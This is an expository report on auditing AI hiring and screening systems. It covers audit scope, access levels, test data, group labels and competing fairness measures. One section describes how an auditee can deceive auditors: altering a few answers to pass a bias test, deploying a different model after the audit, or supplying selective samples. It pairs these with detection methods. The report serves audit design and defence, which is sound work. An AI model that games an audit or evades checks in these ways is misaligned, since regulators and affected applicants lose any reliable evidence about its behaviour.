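# Standardised audits of AI systems for bias, explainability and security: what a protocol must specify and who should maintain it

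## What an AI audit is and what it means to standardise one

An AI audit is an independent examination of an AI system in which an auditor gathers evidence and compares it with stated criteria. Employers, lenders and welfare agencies use AI systems to rank applicants, estimate credit risk and select claims for investigation, and lawmakers have turned to audits to find out whether such systems treat people lawfully. An audit protocol is a written procedure that specifies what the auditor tests, how, against what criteria, and what the report must contain. Two auditors who follow the same protocol on the same system should reach the same result, or at least differ for reasons a reader can trace.

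These audits examine bias, explainability and security. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021) defines bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of some people, groups or objects compared with others. This definition includes differences nobody objects to, such as a hiring system's preference for qualified candidates, so auditors look for unwanted bias, especially between protected groups. Members of a protected group share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which the law forbids discrimination. Explainability is the degree to which people can explain how a system reaches its decisions. Security is the protection of a system's data, model and operation against unauthorised access and use. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists tampering with training data and theft of the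 model among the common security concerns.

### Audits and their neighbours

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, which India adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), defines an audit by its independence, its evidence and its criteria. The criteria matter most. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) requires them to be conditions that an auditor can observe or verify, precise enough to leave no doubt about whether the evidence satisfies them. "The system should be fair" is too vague to qualify, but an auditor can verify that a report gives the separate rates at which the system recommends men and women.

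A test is narrower than an audit. Running a thousand CVs through a screening model and counting the men and women it recommends is a test. The two counts become audit evidence once an independent person has checked how they were produced and compared them with a criterion.

An impact assessment is broader than an audit but less conclusive. The organisation that builds or uses the system usually carries it out, asking whom the system could harm and how badly, and produces a ranked list of risks. Lam and colleagues hold that an audit must end in a finding such as pass or fail, because regulators, customers and the people affected need something they can act on. Certification comes after an audit. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) describes it as the final confirmation that a system, a method or an organisation has met its requirements. Certifying an organisation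 therefore does not certify the systems it runs.

Investigations by journalists and researchers are the hardest case to classify, because many writers call them audits too. Nandi (2025) does so in *Audits as Instruments of Principled AI Governance*. In one of her examples, researchers at MIT tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women against 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. Lam and colleagues exclude such work because the investigators had no formal access to the system and were not trying to give anyone assurance about it. The disagreement is partly about words, but the two kinds of work also differ in method. An investigator can look where a fault seems most likely and needs to document only one, while an auditor has to work through every criterion and must be able to report that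 the system passed.

### Who carries out the audit

Audits also differ by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, the developer examines its own system, using its own staff or outsiders acting on its behalf. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as when an employer inspects a screening tool before buying it. A third-party auditor is independent of both. Internal auditors have the best access and can catch a fault before release, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that outsiders do not find internal audits credible, partly because the results are rarely shared outside the company.

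Writers use these labels differently. Nandi uses "second-party" for audits that a company commissions from an outside firm, and her examples are two sellers of hiring software, Pymetrics and HireVue. Critics accused HireVue of quoting its audit selectively to suggest that its products were free of bias, while a non-disclosure agreement covered the report itself. Lam and colleagues would accept an auditor paid by the organisation whose system is being audited, if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. The same commissioned audit can therefore be second-party to one writer and third-party to another, so it is unclear who may carry out the audit if a protocol specifies only "a third-party audit".

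### Two things called a standard

Much of the confusion about standardised AI audits comes from the word "standard". Standards bodies have committees that write technical documents by consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a federation of national standards bodies, and it runs a joint subcommittee on AI with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Some of the subcommittee's documents cover how an organisation manages AI, while others cover how people test a system.

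ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management standard. It requires an organisation to have an AI policy, named people responsible for carrying it out, a procedure for assessing risks and impacts, a schedule of internal audits and a way of correcting faults. It does not require any particular test result. The organisation decides what to measure, how and when. It must document how it verifies its systems, but it also sets the criteria. One example in the guidance is the F1 score, a figure between 0 and 1 that drops when a model makes many false positives or false negatives. The organisation may choose F1 as the measure for its system and then decide what value is good enough.

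Suppose that two employers use the same CV-screening model. The first requires an F1 score of 0.9 and compares the model's selection rates for men and women, meaning the share of each group that receives the favourable decision. The second accepts 0.7 and never breaks its results down by sex, because its risk assessment concluded that other controls are sufficient. Both could conform to ISO/IEC 42001. If the model selected women at half the rate of men in both firms, only the first employer would know. A strict certification auditor could question the second employer's reasoning, but the standard contains no figure that the auditor could use to overrule it.

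Danish Standards, the national body that sells the standard in Denmark, openly presents it in *ISO/IEC 42001* as a practical way of managing risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The certificate is still useful, because an auditor who wants logs, test records and the name of the person in charge will probably get them sooner from a company that conforms. The standard is also spreading. Slovenia published the European edition, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), in May 2026.

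Standards for testing AI systems are newer. ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) appeared in November 2025 and adapts an existing software testing series to AI. The testing company SGS welcomed it in *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) as the first milestone of a series that complements ISO/IEC 42001. The next part, ISO/IEC's *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (2026), was still a draft in February 2026. Separate documents cover single properties. ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) offers techniques for reducing bias, and its *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) describes methods of explanation.

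An auditor can learn a lot from these documents, but they don't specify which tests to run. The 2025 overview takes a risk-based approach, in which testers choose techniques according to the risks they see, so two testers who see different risks may run different tests. The ISO/IEC report on bias describes several measures of fairness and leaves the reader to choose among them. It does not define fairness, on the grounds that the idea varies too much between cultures and settings. That position is defensible for an international committee, but auditors still have to make the hardest decisions themselves.

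### An audit with no common standard behind it

In the meantime, auditors may write their own criteria, as BABL AI, an auditing firm in Iowa, did for HackerRank. HackerRank runs online tests for job candidates, and had a system that photographs them through their webcams during a test and flags signs of cheating, such as an empty chair or a second face. It hired BABL AI to audit the system as though it fell under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires a yearly bias audit, and BABL AI wrote its criteria to fit that law. In a July 2024 statement in BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024), the lead auditor, Shea Brown, explained that the firm had worked to the standards and references set out in its own report because of the "current absence of generally accepted standards" for auditing algorithms.

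HackerRank ran the tests, not the auditor, BABL AI. It had too little data about its own candidates, so it used FairFace, a public set of 108,501 photographs of faces from Flickr, labelled by race and sex. A face counted as selected if the system did not flag it. The selection rate was 1.000 for every group, and so was every impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. BABL AI gave the system an overall "PASS".

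The pass meant that HackerRank's testing, governance and risk assessment satisfied the criteria of its auditor, BABL AI. BABL AI stated that it had not certified the model as "bias-free" and warned that the test data were limited in amount and quality. An impact ratio below 0.8, the usual warning line in American employment practice, would not have failed the system automatically under those criteria, but HackerRank would have had to justify it.

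Nearly every number in the summary depends on a choice that another auditor could have made differently. The test counted single photographs, whereas the live system reports a missing face only when it finds none in 90 per cent of a session's images, a difference that BABL AI itself pointed out. Results on Flickr pictures may not predict how the system performs on webcam images from a badly lit bedroom. HackerRank described a sample of 100 images per category, but the results show 2,000 for each combination of race and sex in the source data. FairFace has seven racial groups and the results have four, and the totals add up only if Middle Eastern faces went into the "Asian" row. A second auditor who used webcam images, whole sessions or a different grouping could have called the result an independent bias audit just as fairly.

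Lam and colleagues, all of whom had ties to BABL AI, distinguish direct assessment, in which the auditor tests the system, from indirect verification, in which the auditor checks tests that the auditee has run. They favour verification, partly because it is more efficient and partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may lack the independence to judge them. The drawback, which the firm acknowledges in *BABL AI: Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* on the British government's website, is that companies "can still lie, hide problems, or modify testing results" without the auditors noticing.

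The position had changed only in part by April 2026, when *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?* (Brown, 2026) described BABL AI's current practice. The firm works under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on matters other than financial statements, which covers how an auditor gathers evidence, reports and stays independent. Accountants use the standard for many subjects, so it contains no measure of bias in hiring software. For that, BABL AI applies criteria that Brown calls "proprietary", so a reader who wants to compare its pass with another firm's has to compare the two sets of criteria first. A firm that works this way can be careful and honest, and BABL AI published the criteria it used for HackerRank, which is more than many auditors do.

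### What a protocol has to fix

The differences between AI systems are a good argument against a single test for all of them, but a much weaker one against a common procedure for one type, such as CV-screening tools. NIST advises that human judgement should settle both the measures and the threshold values, and the ISO/IEC report on bias points out that sorting people by age may be unacceptable in hiring and necessary in medicine. A common procedure for one type of system lets people make the judgement about measures and thresholds once, in public and before anyone has seen the results, instead of separately in each contract between an auditor and a client.

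*capAI*, published in March 2022 while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, is a written procedure covering five stages in the life of an AI system, from design to retirement. An organisation that follows it produces a confidential internal review, a datasheet for a public EU database and an optional scorecard for customers. The procedure is meant for conformity assessment, the process of showing that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. But the organisation applies it to itself, so it standardises something close to a first-party audit.

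A protocol for outside auditors needs supporting institutions. Accreditation is an authoritative body's formal confirmation that an auditor or laboratory is competent for a defined task. Empanelment, a term common in India, means admission to a government list of private auditors from which auditees may or must choose. A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which firms test systems under a regulator's supervision, for a limited time and on agreed conditions. Regulators can use a sandbox to try out a test method before they require it of everyone.

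Whoever writes the protocol, it has to settle the following:

1. The object: which system, in which version and with which settings, and whether the unit under test is a single output or the whole decision.
2. Access: whether the auditor sees only inputs and outputs (black-box access) or also the model's parameters and code (white-box access), and who runs the tests.
3. The measures of bias, together with the groups to compare and the data to use.
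4. The pass rule, including the tolerance, which is the largest disparity or error that the audit will accept.
5. Explanation tests, to establish whether the reasons given for a decision reflect what produced it.
6. Security tests: which attacks the auditor attempts, and with how much effort.
7. The report: what it must contain, who may read it and how it states the limits of the evidence.
8. The re-test: how long a result remains valid, and which changes to the system end its validity sooner.
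9. The auditor: what competence and independence the work demands, and who pays for it.

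## What is tested and what the auditor may see

An audit protocol must first define the boundaries of the system being audited, because the same tool can pass within one boundary and fail within another. For a CV-screening tool, an auditor could test the model that scores the CVs, the product and settings the recruiter uses, or the whole hiring process, including its human reviewers.

### The boundary of the audit

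*Checklist for AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell's report for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), distinguishes between the model, the system and the process. The model is the trained algorithm. The system is all the technology around it, such as a transport app in which a model predicts demand and other software adjusts the price. The process runs from when a case enters the workflow to the decision and how people use it.

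Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a model scores their CVs as follows:

| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 10 |
| 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 |

The average and median scores are both 60 for each sex. At the seller's default cut-off of 50, the tool passes 80 men and 90 women, an impact ratio of 0.89 for the men. But the recruiter has few interview slots and raises the cut-off to 80, so the tool passes only 20 men and 10 women. The women's impact ratio is now 0.5, although the model has not changed.

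A manager then interviews all 30 and offers jobs to six men and three women. That is 30 per cent of each group, so an audit of the interviews alone would find nothing wrong either. Over the whole process, men were twice as likely as women to get an offer.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules of New York City's law on automated hiring tools leave open whether an audit covers the tool alone, the entire decision process or some part of it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report from their own audits that technical decisions before the model runs and human decisions afterwards can greatly affect the outcome. A model's scores show which candidates ranked highly, but not who received or accepted an offer.

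That is a good reason to draw the boundary widely, but human reviewers are much harder to test than software. An auditor can put thousands of CVs through a model in an afternoon. Cen and Alur note that to test people in the same way, the auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring and have them judge a set of applications, and that they could easily misreport whom they would choose. For the human stages, the auditor mostly has to work from records of past decisions. Responsibility also differs between the seller and the employer, since the seller may not know the employer's cut-off and the employer usually cannot retrain the model.

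For hiring, a workable clause would require the auditor to test the product at the employer's actual settings and at a few nearby cut-offs, and to report selection rates separately for each human stage so that readers can see where a disparity arises. If the product contains a language model, the settings also include the written instructions that accompany each CV and any filter on the output. Galdon Clavell's checklist includes the system's name and version, a version history, the cut-off values and the roles of the people involved. Without these, nobody can tell later whether the report describes the system in use.

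### What each kind of access can show

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several levels of access. With black-box access, auditors can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. White-box access adds the model's parameters, its internal activity as it processes an input, and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access adds only some of this, such as the probabilities behind an output. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data, source code and the developer's own test results. Cen and Alur count source code as part of white-box access instead, so a protocol should list the items the auditor receives rather than rely on these labels.

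| Access | Bias | Explanations | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Differences in selection and error rates on the cases tested | Whether changing an input changes the output | Attacks that succeed, but no proof that others would fail |
| Model internals | Whether the model represents a protected characteristic internally | Some evidence on whether a stated reason matches the computation | Resistance to stronger attacks, and harmful abilities that further training can bring back |
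| Documents, training data and staff | Possible origins of a disparity | What the designers intended the model to weigh | Signs of tampered training data, and faults the developer already knows about |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access alone is too weak for a rigorous audit. An AI system accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors choose inputs by rules of thumb and can miss failures outside the usual tests. A finite number of queries can reveal a fault but cannot rule one out without further assumptions. A system may also pass simple tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the tests can correct the outputs for those cases alone.

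White-box access helps an auditor find failures because the auditor can use the model's parameters to compute how a small change to each part of an input would change the output, then use the result to construct an input that makes the system fail. Many black-box attacks are cruder versions of this method or were first built on a different, open model.

Internal access can also provide evidence that something is absent. In one of the paper's examples, an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to users' politics. Black-box tests could only produce many conversations in which it did not. If the model's internal activity did not represent whether a user had said they were liberal or conservative, the auditor would have much stronger evidence that the chatbot treats both groups alike. The same test could check whether a CV-scoring model represents an applicant's sex, though finding that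 it does would not prove that the model uses this information.

*Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by the practising auditor mathbabe, replies that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not why. Finding the cause is a job for whoever repairs the system, and an auditor who was also paid for repairs would have an incentive to find fixable problems. The author uses every available historical record, and no invented inputs, to see how the system treated actual people. On this view, if a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, its internal reasoning doesn't matter.

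This is convincing for bias in a system with a long record, because discrimination law is largely about how people fare. It is much weaker for a model the employer installed last month. It also fails for security, since a year of applications from honest candidates reveals very little about what a hostile one could do. Casper and colleagues draw most of their evidence from large language and image models, so they show less about what internal access would add to a bias audit of a simple scoring tool.

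Cen and Alur take a middle position and argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. Training data can suggest a problem, for instance if they contain few women, but developers can build very different models from the same data, and likewise from the same training procedure or model design. Only the trained model gives direct evidence of how the system behaves. Black-box tests also suit a protocol because auditors can apply the same procedure to products with entirely different internals, as long as the inputs and outputs have the same form.

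Documents can still reveal problems that no reasonable set of queries would. Cen and Alur recount that around 2017, Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, but an auditor who had read the ranking formula could have asked about it much earlier. However, the documents may not exist. Verma and colleagues write in *Can AI be Auditable?* that developers often regard record-keeping as slow and optional. Interviews with staff can fill some of the gaps.

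### Secrecy, cost and review rooms

Companies object to wider access mainly because of trade secrets, and the law gives them some support. The section on risk assessments in California's consumer privacy law does not require a business to reveal trade secrets, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires auditors of large platforms to keep what they learn confidential. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable secret. They also stress cost, because an audit tailored to each model's internals needs scarce specialists and is hard to repeat across hundreds of products.

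Casper and colleagues answer the secrecy objection with three safeguards. Developers can let auditors test a model's internals through a remote interface that doesn't release its parameters. They can admit auditors to a secure room on their own premises, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Contracts can also require confidentiality, as they do in financial auditing. The remote interface is the least mature safeguard, since an auditor could reconstruct the model from some combinations of harmless-looking outputs. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests.

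Review rooms address concerns about secrecy but make audits more expensive. A protocol for hiring tools could reasonably require black-box access, complete decision logs, documents and interviews in every audit, and reserve the review room for claims that depend on the system's internals. It should also require auditors to state what access they had, because "no vulnerability found" is weak evidence if the auditor could only type into a web form.

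### Choosing the test data

Historical records show how the system treated real applicants. Under New York's rules, according to Cen and Alur, an auditor may use other test data only if there are too few historical records for a statistically significant result, and the published summary must then explain why and describe where the data came from. An employer may leave some periods out of the historical data if it discloses the omission. The rules are less strict about the data's geographic origin. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino saw population breakdowns in published audits that made them doubt whether the data came from New York at all, and they recommend using only the last 12 months of hiring relevant to the city.

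Even good records omit people who never saw the advertisement or who gave up on the application form. Old records may also come from an earlier version of the model, or from a time when the recruiter used a lower cut-off.

Purpose-built sets let the auditor control the comparison. The auditor might write pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's first name, so that any difference in score within a pair is hard to attribute to qualifications. But the pairs cannot show how the model scores the real pool, where men and women may differ in their job titles, career breaks and hobbies, and the model may respond to those instead. The Flickr photographs in the HackerRank audit had a similar limitation.

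Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates, usually by imitating real ones. They protect privacy and can supply many examples of a rare group. However, the program can reproduce only the patterns that its designers specified or its source data contain. If the source has 15 disabled applicants, generating 5,000 more adds no information about disabled people. A sound protocol would use historical records for the main result, matched pairs to look for direct effects, and synthetic records to test unusual inputs, and would report the results of each separately.

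### Finding out who belongs to which group

Auditors cannot compare groups without knowing which applicants belong to them, and many employers have never asked. Asking applicants directly is the most reliable method, and New York's rules forbid auditors to use inferred labels instead. Cen and Alur note that applicants who did not report their race or sex therefore drop out of the corresponding analysis, so an employer with thousands of records may still need synthetic data to reach a significant result. Applicants who do not answer may also differ from those who do, for instance because they expect discrimination.

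Where the law allows it, an auditor can infer sex from first names, or ethnicity from surnames and addresses. Even random errors in these inferences can make a disparity look smaller. Suppose an employer selects 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, an impact ratio of 0.75. If the groups are equally large and the inference mislabels one person in five, one-fifth of the people labelled "women" are men, and the selection rate for that group is 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 60 = 48 per cent. The rate for those labelled "men" falls to 57 per cent. The measured impact ratio is then 0.84, which is above the American warning line of 0.8 even though the true ratio is below it.

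Non-random errors in inferred race labels can exaggerate a disparity. If the method labels Black applicants from mostly white districts as white, and employers select those applicants more often than other Black applicants, the applicants still labelled Black will have a lower selection rate than Black applicants as a whole. An auditor who has to infer labels should check the method on people who have reported their group, and publish the error rate with the audit result.

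In Europe the obstacle is data protection law, which restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin and health, but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them or market them under their own name) if they needed such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved that exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to organisations that use high-risk systems (deployers) and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026.

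Under the article's strict conditions, the organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job. It must pseudonymise the sensitive data, control and document who sees them, and record why it needed them. It must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The article also bars other parties from receiving or accessing the data. Read literally, this could stop an employer from giving a third-party auditor a file of applicants' ethnic origins, even to help detect and correct bias, which is the article's purpose. The auditor could instead send a program that runs on the employer's computers and returns only totals for each group. The auditor would then depend on labels that only the employer can inspect, so the protocol would need some supervised check of them. Regulators should settle whether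 an external auditor counts as another party before anyone writes a European protocol that assumes either answer.

According to the National Law Review, Europe's data protection authorities, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, recommended in January 2026 that the processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, argues that the final law "weakens or complicates" the safeguards on such data. The legislators kept the old conditions but let many more organisations rely on them. They also stated that the extension creates no duty to look for bias, so an auditor may still find that the employer holds no labels.

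### When the auditee controls the evidence

An auditee can mislead an auditor by selecting favourable records, manipulating explanations, answering test queries differently from real ones, or submitting one version of the system and running another. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino find that organisations seeking audits today are strongly committed to compliance, but a compulsory protocol will also apply to organisations that are not.

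*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advertising library for scam advertisements. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names they used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that came up. As a result, the library gave too favourable an impression of the platform.

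A declared audit of a hiring model has the same weakness, and a company can sometimes cheat its way to a pass by changing very few answers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that, with 400 test cases split equally between two groups, a company whose disparity exceeds the tolerance by one percentage point needs to change only two answers to pass, because each change moves a group's selection rate by half a percentage point. If the auditor knew the true answers to five of the 400 cases, and the company could not tell which, the chance of catching the company would be only about 2.5 per cent. Smaller groups make cheating easier because each altered answer moves the group's rate more.

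The proposed remedy is to make the company answer a much larger set of cases and use a cryptographic method that lets the auditor read some of the answers without revealing which ones. A dishonest company then has to alter answers throughout the larger set. In experiments on credit, criminal justice and hate speech data, this often roughly doubled the estimated chance of detection. The chance stayed very low where the smaller group made up only 8 per cent of the cases, even with 50 known answers. The estimates assume that the company wants an 80 per cent chance of passing, but a company willing to accept a lower chance could alter fewer answers.

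A company can answer the auditor honestly and still deploy a different model afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a deployed model that agrees with the audited one on every case the auditor checked but may differ on all the others. If the audited model selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women, the company could create the largest possible gap by accepting the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 500 accepted women. If the auditor has checked 200 decisions, at least 800 of these 1,000 reversals remain possible, enough for a gap of 80 percentage points. Larger audits shrink the possible gap, but only very large ones close it. This worst case assumes that the company can build any model it likes, and the gaps were smaller in experiments with ordinary types of model.

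Version fingerprints are the most direct protection against a switch. A fingerprint is a short code computed from the system's files, and practically any change to the files produces a different code. The auditor records it during the audit, and an inspector can later compute it again and compare. Galdon Clavell's checklist includes something similar, a digital signature over the entire software package. The fingerprint has to cover the settings as well as the model, or the recruiter's new cut-off will go unnoticed. It cannot prove that the live service runs the fingerprinted files, and an employer that rents a language model from another company may have no files to fingerprint. In that case the auditor can keep a confidential set of inputs and compare the answers over time, allowing for some random variation. Legitimate updates will also change the fingerprint, so the protocol must specify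 which updates require a re-test.

The auditor should draw the sample, because the auditee may supply records selectively. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) shows that a sample chosen by the auditee can look representative and pass even though the full data would fail. The auditor needs a list of all the decisions in the period and picks cases from it at random. To check that the list is complete, the auditor compares its length with an outside figure, such as the number of applications that a job site forwarded. Large samples make any remaining selection easier to detect.

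Unannounced queries test whether the system behaves the same way outside a declared audit. The auditor submits test applications through the ordinary web page and compares the results with those from the declared audit. Galdon Clavell recommends such "adversarial" testing for high-risk systems, partly to verify what the auditee has supplied. Test applications waste recruiters' time and may breach a website's terms, so the protocol should authorise them in advance and limit their number.

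Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators examine a small, random share of audited systems in depth, running each one alongside its developers and auditors to verify the data. The chance of being checked would give every auditee a reason to be honest, provided that the regulator can demand access. The 2026 amendments, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, give the EU's AI Office that power over the AI systems it supervises directly. The Office may order access to a system, inspect premises, question staff, appoint independent auditors to assist it and fine companies for misleading answers. A private auditor working under an ordinary contract has none of these powers and can only refuse to give an opinion.

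## Measures of bias and why a protocol must choose among them

An auditor with reliable records of the applicants, their groups and the system's decisions must still choose which measure of bias to calculate. The same decisions can look fair by one measure and discriminatory by another.

### Five measures of the same decisions

Suppose 200 people from group A and 200 from group B apply for a job. In group A 100 are qualified, and in group B 40 are. A screening tool selects 80 per cent of the qualified applicants and 10 per cent of the unqualified ones in each group. It therefore picks 80 + 10 = 90 people from group A and 32 + 16 = 48 from group B.

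| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 90 ÷ 200 = 45% | 48 ÷ 200 = 24% |
| Impact ratio | selection rate ÷ highest group's selection rate | 1.00 | 24 ÷ 45 = 0.53 |
| True positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 80 ÷ 100 = 80% | 32 ÷ 40 = 80% |
| False positive rate | unqualified but selected ÷ all unqualified | 10 ÷ 100 = 10% | 16 ÷ 160 = 10% |
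| Precision | qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 80 ÷ 90 = 89% | 32 ÷ 48 = 67% |

A qualified applicant has the same chance of being selected in either group, and so does an unqualified one. Yet group B's impact ratio is far below the American warning threshold of 0.8. Among the candidates the tool selects, one in three from group B is unqualified, compared with one in nine from group A.

Audit reports often use the research names for equality on these measures. In the definitions below, D = 1 means that an applicant is selected, Y = 1 means that the applicant is qualified, and G is the applicant's group. Demographic parity means that the probability of selection, P(D = 1 | G), is the same for every group. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named equal true positive rates, P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G), "equal opportunity". If the false positive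 rates, P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G), are equal too, the tool satisfies "equalized odds". Predictive parity means equal precision, P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G).

Selection rates have a large practical advantage because an auditor can calculate them without knowing who was qualified. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino give this as the likely reason New York City chose them. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to requiring equal selection rates. First, an employer could choose carefully in group A and at random in group B, and still pass if the percentages matched. This can happen without ill will if the tool was trained on data from very few people in group B. Second, the requirement rules out a perfect tool wherever the groups differ in qualifications. In the example, a perfect tool would select 100 people from group A and 40 from group B, an impact ratio of 0.40, which is worse than the flawed tool's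 0.53.

Comparing true positive rates addresses the complaint of a qualified person whom the tool rejected, but it is hard to establish who is qualified. Employers see how the people they hired perform but seldom learn anything about those they turned away, and managers' past ratings may reflect old discrimination. Suppose that 60 people in group B are qualified but the records show only 40. The tool picks 32 of those 40 and 10 per cent, or two, of the 20 wrongly recorded as unqualified. Its true positive rate for group B is then 34 out of 60, or 57 per cent, while the audit reports 80 per cent. The measure also leaves fewer cases to count, as *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) points out, because it uses only people known to be qualified. In this example, the audit can use 40 members of group B instead of 200.

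Precision matters most to the recruiter, and measuring it requires outcomes only for the people selected. But a tool could reach high precision in group B by selecting a few outstanding candidates and rejecting the other qualified ones.

A protocol must specify how to compare groups as well as which measure to use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the choice between a difference and a ratio can determine whether an audit detects discrimination. For example, selection rates of 4 and 2 per cent differ by two points and give an impact ratio of 0.5, while rates of 60 and 50 per cent differ by ten points and give a ratio of 0.83.

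### Why unequal base rates force a choice

The base rate is the share of a group that is qualified, 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that ties it to the error rates and precision. With p for the base rate, it reads:

False positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × true positive rate

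The first factor, p ÷ (1 − p), is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. If both groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, group B's false positive rate must be a quarter of group A's. So if base rates differ, a tool with equal precision across groups cannot also have both equal false positive rates and equal true positive rates across them. The only useful exception is a tool that never selects an unqualified person, since both groups' false positive rates are then zero.

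A developer who corrects the example tool on one measure makes it worse on another. To raise precision in group B to 89 per cent while still finding 32 qualified people, the tool must cut the number of unqualified people it selects from 16 to four. An unqualified applicant from group A is then four times as likely to be selected as one from group B, and the impact ratio falls from 0.53 to 0.40. If the developer instead equalises selection rates by selecting 90 people from group B, at least 50 of them will be unqualified, because the group has only 40 qualified members, and precision there cannot exceed 44 per cent.

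Chouldechova examined a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so a score that was equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

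Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, so that 70 per cent of the people in each group who score 0.7 turn out to be qualified. The average score of qualified people must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of unqualified people. All three conditions can hold together only if the available information allows perfect prediction or the groups have equal base rates. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it covers human judges as well as algorithms. They also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

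These theorems do not establish how large the remaining disparities must be. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality. If practitioners accept differences of up to five percentage points, and base rates differ by less than about 20 points, many combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate (the share of qualified people rejected) and precision become possible. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) supports this position and cites tests on 18 datasets.

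This is encouraging for groups with similar base rates, but less so for an auditor than it first appears. Bell and colleagues used the true outcomes to search for acceptable selections, so they showed that such selections exist, but not that a developer could train a model to find them. On one set of Ukrainian exam results, no selection met the limits even though the base rates of male and female students differed by only 6.4 points. In the example tool, the two groups' base rates differ by 30 points, which is outside the favourable range. If the developer leaves group A alone and lowers both of group B's error rates by five points, the tool selects 34 qualified and eight unqualified people from group B. Precision in group B rises to 81 per cent, still eight points short. The three measures in this analysis also exclude selection rates, which are the measure New York requires.

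An auditor can report all five measures, but a protocol cannot treat every disparity as a failure, because almost any useful tool would then fail whenever base rates differ. The protocol must specify in advance which disparity counts against the system and which ones are reported only to help readers understand it.

### When the tool gives a score

Many hiring tools rate candidates from 0 to 100 and leave the decision to the recruiter, so there is no selection rate to calculate. *§ 5-300 Definitions*, in the Rules of the City of New York, instead defines a scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by that of the highest-scoring group.

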